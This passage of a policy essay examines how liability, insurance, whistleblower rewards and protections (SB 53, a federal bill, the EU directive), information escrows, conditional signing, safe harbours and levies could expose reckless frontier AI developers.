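The largest disasters would cost more than all the developers together could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt every firm, further damage gives no one more reason to intervene. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no court would remain to collect the money. An American rule would also be hard to enforce against developers in China, although their accidents could harm Americans.

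### Insurers as monitors

An insurer has a financial reason to watch a developer, because it pays if something goes wrong. It can demand access before it sells a policy, charge careless firms more, or refuse to cover them. Suppose an insurer covers A for up to $10 billion against the disaster in the example above. Lowering the yearly chance of that disaster from 2% to 1% would save the insurer $100 million a year on average, enough to pay 200 inspectors $500,000 each. The insurer also loses little by confronting A, since it can raise the premium without publicly accusing A.

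Insurers have a mixed record elsewhere. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that they have spread good practices, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules. But they have also charged too little in order to win customers, and have encouraged companies to comply superficially or hide information that could expose them to lawsuits. Insurance itself can make a company careless, so it improves safety only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets this effect.

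Trout expects insurers to help most with rare catastrophes that harm people other than a product's customers, because market pressure does least to prevent them. He proposes that governments require the leading developers to insure against these catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised mutual. A single insurer could compare all the developers and would not have to relax its standards to keep customers. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. He works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, although the company did not fund his research.

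Pricing would be difficult, because insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their frequency. In the example, an insurer that put the risk at 0.2% when it was really 2% would charge about a tenth of the right premium and see little reason to pay for inspectors. An insurer also has no financial stake in damage above the policy's limit, which in this case is $10 billion of the $200 billion in damage. It has no commercial reason to publish what it finds either. Unless the law required insurers to report serious dangers, a regulator might learn only that a developer's premium had gone up.

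## Whether rewards, legal protection and joint reporting bring out true accusations

Insurers and rival firms can pressure a careless developer only if somebody tells them what its managers have decided. That person is usually an employee, who may lose their salary, unvested shares and right to stay in the country for speaking. No single reform deals with all of these losses, and the best-known reforms were designed for reporting conduct that is already illegal.

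### Paying people who report

Rewards can make up for some of the money an employee loses to retaliation, but they don't prevent it. The United States has two large reward programmes. One is under the False Claims Act, which lets people who know of fraud against the federal government sue on its behalf. The suit stays secret while the Justice Department investigates and decides whether to take it over. A successful whistleblower usually gets at most 25% of the money recovered if the department takes over the case, and at least 25% if it doesn't. According to the department, whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the year to September 2025, and settlements and judgments under the Act came to more than $6.8 billion.

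The other programme, run by the SEC, pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected to people whose original information leads to a case with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) put total awards since the programme began at more than $2.2 billion. Payments fell from $600 million in 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. By August 2026, the SEC had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people for fiscal year 2026. An employee who reports today can't know how generous the SEC will be when the case ends.

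Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counted about 27,000 tips, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. Excluding those 12,000, the year's awards averaged about $4,000 per tip. Someone with good documents could expect far more, but probably not soon.

The evidence that rewards bring in more reports is fairly good. Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments, cited by Beri and Baker, found that people are more likely to report wrongdoing when they can earn money by doing so. The review found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens people's moral reasons for reporting. In a laboratory game in Butler, Serra and Spagnolo's *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), rewards increased reporting and did little to weaken the influence of other people's approval or disapproval.

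*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) compared actual False Claims Act suits across parts of the United States where appeals courts had made suing more or less rewarding for whistleblowers. Stronger incentives led to more suits. They also raised the share of suits that the government joined and the share that settled, whereas one would expect both to fall if money mainly attracted bad cases. Settlements are an imperfect measure of truth, because a company may settle a weak case to avoid a trial, but Dyck and colleagues also found no sign of extra groundless claims where rewards were available.

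Money is rarely the only motive, even for people who stand to receive a lot of it. Beri and Baker cite interviews with 26 drug-industry whistleblowers who had all sued under the False Claims Act. The reasons they gave most often were integrity, justice and altruism. Half reported health problems caused by stress. A reward may therefore matter most to someone who already wants to speak but has a family to support.

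### When there is no fine to share

Both American programmes pay a share of the fine, so neither would pay an employee who reports a reckless but lawful risk. Even when the developer has broken the law, the maximum fine can be too low for a share of it to make up for what the employee loses by reporting. Suppose the researcher from earlier, who would forfeit $2 million in shares, has a 10% chance that a report leads to a fine and would receive 20% of it. The fine would have to be $100 million for the researcher to break even on average. SB 53 offers no rewards, but if it paid 20% of its $1 million maximum fine, the researcher's expected reward would be $20,000.

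Securities law partly solves this problem. A developer that misleads investors about its safety may owe a large penalty, and an employee who proves it could qualify for an SEC award. But the offence is deceiving investors, so the SEC would have no grounds to punish a developer that candidly told its shareholders its next model might kill people.

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical system called fine-insured bounties. The law sets a large fine for a prohibited act and pays it as a bounty to whoever first proves the act in court. Everyone who might commit the act must carry insurance that covers the fine. Suppose releasing a frontier model without specified tests carried a fine of $500 million. An employee with a 10% chance of proving a breach would have an expected gain of $50 million, far more than the shares at stake are worth. The insurer would owe the $500 million if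 anyone proved a breach, so it would have a strong reason to check that the developer had run the tests.

Bounties this large would create new problems. Beri and Baker point out that a reward has to be smaller than the penalty, or the offender and the accuser could break the law together and split the money. Compulsory insurance makes this worse, because if the insurer pays the whole $500 million fine, the developer and a friendly accuser profit from collusion even when the bounty is only half the fine. Insurers would need to make developers pay part of each fine. An employee might also wait for a small breach to become a large one, although the SEC discourages delay by cutting awards, as it did eight times in fiscal 2025.

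Fine-insured bounties also still depend on someone being able to prove that a developer broke a rule. They would work well for "run these tests and publish the results" but badly for "do not be reckless", which would require a court to decide whether the risk was justified. Legislators would first have to turn the most important precautions into specific duties.

### What three laws protect

Legal protection compensates employees for retaliation and may deter companies from retaliating. California's SB 53 is in force, but the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is only a bill. The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

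| | SB 53 | Federal bill | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Employees responsible for the risk of serious safety incidents; any employee who reports a breach of the law | Current and former employees and contractors | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others; relatives and colleagues also get protection |
| What they can report | Breaches of the law; certain dangers to more than 50 people or $1 billion of property | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger"; security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act |
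| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities, managers | Regulators, prosecutors, Congress, managers | The employer, authorities and, under some conditions, the public |
| Remedy | Court orders, damages, legal fees; a fine of up to $10,000 for the company | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees | Varies by country, but must include compensation and interim relief |
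| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January | Not passed | Applies to the AI Act since August |

California's law gives employees strong procedural protection. According to its text on FindLaw, an employee must show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A judge can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees.

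The law protects a much narrower group of people. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law excludes contractors and outside evaluators, though frontier developers often hire contractors to attack their models in search of flaws. It applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have crossed that threshold, though others may have done so without announcing it.

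The federal bill would cover more people and more kinds of danger, but it will lapse if it does not pass by early January, and its supporters would then have to start again in a new Congress. In June 2026, Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's version had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke (2026), *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Meanwhile, a bipartisan draft could weaken California's law by overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call (2026), *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

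Double back pay may not cover a researcher's largest loss if the court doesn't count shares as pay. Suppose a developer dismisses a researcher who earns $400,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in shares. If the researcher wins in court two years later, they have lost $2.8 million. Double back pay would be $1.6 million if the court counts only salary, and $5.6 million if it also counts the shares. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. They also want the bill to forbid retaliation through an employee's visa, which it doesn't mention. They support the bill and work with AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in wider protection, but anyone can check these gaps against the bill's text.

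Proving retaliation would remain difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a risky product launch. The company said that her objections played no part in the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Gitau and colleagues suggest that courts should presume retaliation whenever a company punishes someone within 90 days of a report. That would help honest whistleblowers, but an employee who expected to be dismissed for poor work could file a report to gain 90 days of protection.

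### Testing the laws on a lawful but reckless release

A hypothetical engineer in San Francisco helps train models at an AI company. Internal tests show that the company's next model would let ordinary criminals break into hospital networks. The managers read the results and release the model on schedule. The company publishes every document that California requires, and its safety framework doesn't cover this kind of attack, so it has broken no American law.

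SB 53 would probably not protect the engineer who reported this. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers models that give expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that commit serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and models that escape their developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside this definition, however many people it harms. If the model had instead helped people make nerve gas, the law would protect a safety tester who reported it. It might not protect the engineer, because it is unclear whether someone who trains models counts as responsible for safety incidents.

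Under the federal bill, the hospital attacks would very likely count as a "substantial and specific danger". But the engineer can report a danger only if the company has failed "to appropriately respond" to it. Gitau and colleagues object that no other federal whistleblower law has this condition and that the bill doesn't define it. A company that had added a weak filter could argue that it had responded, and the engineer would have to judge before reporting whether a court would agree.

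A release that is lawful in California could be a breach in Europe, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee in the company's Paris office could report it with legal protection. The AI Office has had a secure channel for anonymous reports since November 2025, and Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* suggests that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no American office has enough expertise. The engineer could use the channel too, but European employment law would be little help against a dismissal in San Francisco.

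The American provisions protect reports to managers and officials, so none would protect the engineer who went to a newspaper. They make public confrontation safer only indirectly, by helping a regulator get the evidence to challenge the developer, and this works only if the regulator has the power to act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a developer has broken no law. The engineer could therefore make a fully protected report about a lawful danger that leads to no action.

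### Reporting together

Other remedies are meant to spare people from being the first or only accuser. One is the information escrow, a service that holds a report in confidence and releases it only when a set condition is met, such as a second report about the same offender. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic set out the idea in *Information Escrows* (2012). The American nonprofit Callisto uses it for reports of sexual assault, and puts survivors in touch when they have named the same person.

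A matching report also makes an accusation more believable. In the earlier invented example, a disinterested critic's accusations are true 71% of the time. Suppose two employees, acting independently, each accuse reckless developers and careful developers at the same rates as that critic. When both accuse the same developer, they are right 96% of the time. Reports from two people who heard the same rumour are not independent, so an escrow should ask what each person saw directly.

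The drawback is that a lone witness never triggers a match. If a reckless developer has two informed employees and each has a 40% chance of speaking, at least one speaks 64% of the time, but both do so only 16% of the time. An escrow would have to raise each employee's willingness to 80% to expose as many reckless developers as would be exposed without it. That is possible if fear of standing alone is the main obstacle. Otherwise, the service should let people choose a date on which it will disclose their report even without a match, particularly when a dangerous AI release is close.

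Conditional signing applies the same idea to public statements. Suppose ten employees would each sign a statement accusing their company of recklessness, but only if at least five others signed. If they have to sign openly one at a time, nobody goes first, and all ten appear content to outsiders. A trusted organiser could instead collect signatures in secret and promise to publish them only if there were at least six. All ten could then sign safely, because each name would appear only alongside at least five others.

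The result depends heavily on trust in the organiser. If each of the ten has a 70% chance of trusting the service enough to sign, the statement reaches six signatures about 85% of the time. At 50%, that falls to 38%. Potential signers have reason for distrust, because OpenAI has subpoenaed its critics and a court could order an organiser to hand over its list. Encrypting the names so that the organiser can't read them until six people have signed would reduce this danger. A company could also ask a loyal employee to sign to learn what the statement says, though not who else has signed.

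Free riding can also return. When ten people are willing to sign and only six have to, any one of them can leave it to the others. A threshold of ten would remove that temptation, like the all-or-nothing pledge described earlier, but if each has a 70% chance of signing, all ten would sign only 3% of the time. Organisers probably do best with a threshold just high enough to make retaliation awkward.

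Conditional signing could also test Hendrycks's claim about groups that privately agreed with the MisAnthropic Statement. The organisers could have invited them to sign a version that would stay secret until, say, twenty groups had joined. If groups still refused when their donors could not find out, fear of donors would be a less convincing explanation.

### Tests and money that developers don't control

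Outside researchers need protection from account bans and lawsuits more than from dismissal. A safe harbour is a developer's promise not to ban or sue researchers who follow certain rules, such as avoiding harm to users and giving the developer time to fix a flaw. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make this promise voluntarily. A developer that dislikes a finding can argue that the researcher broke the rules, so the promise protects researchers better if an independent party settles such disputes.

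A legislature could make the safe harbour binding. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor had requested, supported safe harbours for outside evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 followed three months later but did not protect evaluators from retaliation. The federal bill also does not cover an evaluator's staff when their employer tests a model in partnership with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone a developer has given access to a non-public system under a written agreement. These evaluators may be the first to notice that a developer has published only its flattering results.

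Even a binding safe harbour would protect only research on models that researchers can already use. A developer could still decline to invite METR back after a critical review, and the safe harbour would not show what managers knew. But it would remove a legal risk for researchers whose work produces evidence that others can check. Most of the public warnings in 2026 lacked such evidence.

Researchers also need money from people who won't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. One solution is a compulsory levy that an independent body distributes. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue would raise $40 million a year, and the developer could not avoid paying by objecting to a report. Five-year grants would protect researchers from whoever controls the body next. Part of the money could pay for a shared legal defence fund, since The Midas Project could not get insurance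 after OpenAI's subpoena. The body might develop favourites, though, or researchers might exaggerate risks to keep the levy in place. Publishing the reasons for each grant would make either problem easier to spot.

### False reports, leaks and unused internal channels

Protecting people who make accusations also makes false accusations safer. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, tested this in a laboratory experiment with employees, managers and prosecutors. When employees could get protection just by claiming to believe their report, they made more true reports and more false ones. The false reports made prosecutors less inclined to investigate, which weakened the deterrent to wrongdoing. Requiring some factual support for a report reduced the problem.

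SB 53 and the federal bill both protect employees who turn out to be wrong, as long as they had reasonable grounds. A stricter standard would silence many people in AI, where the evidence of danger is often a few ambiguous test results. An office that can tell good reports from bad ones is a better safeguard against false accusations. Beri and Baker argue that false reports do little harm to deterrence as long as they rarely succeed, but they cite criticism that the SEC has only 30 to 50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. The SEC can ban people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it banned five in fiscal 2025. A vengeful motive is weak evidence that a report is false, since many successful whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample held a grudge.

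Leaks are more worrying in AI than in most industries because a report about a dangerous capability could explain how to use it. The federal bill would protect a disclosure to any member of Congress, and few congressional offices can safely store instructions for making a pathogen. An employee can usually avoid passing on such information by reporting only that a test took place, when, and who saw the result, and leaving the details for an official with secure facilities. Leaving out the details would also make public disclosure less dangerous. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent, much as the European directive does.

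Companies also worry that rewards and protection will lead staff to go straight to the authorities with problems a manager could have fixed quickly. The SEC doesn't require people to report internally first, but it may pay them more if they do. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, update the person who used it every month, and show the reports to directors every quarter. LawAI points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith, but the law forbids retaliation only if the employee also had reasonable cause for concern. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under this law if the company punished them. A developer that wants to hear such worries first could promise in its contracts not to punish anyone who raises one in good faith.
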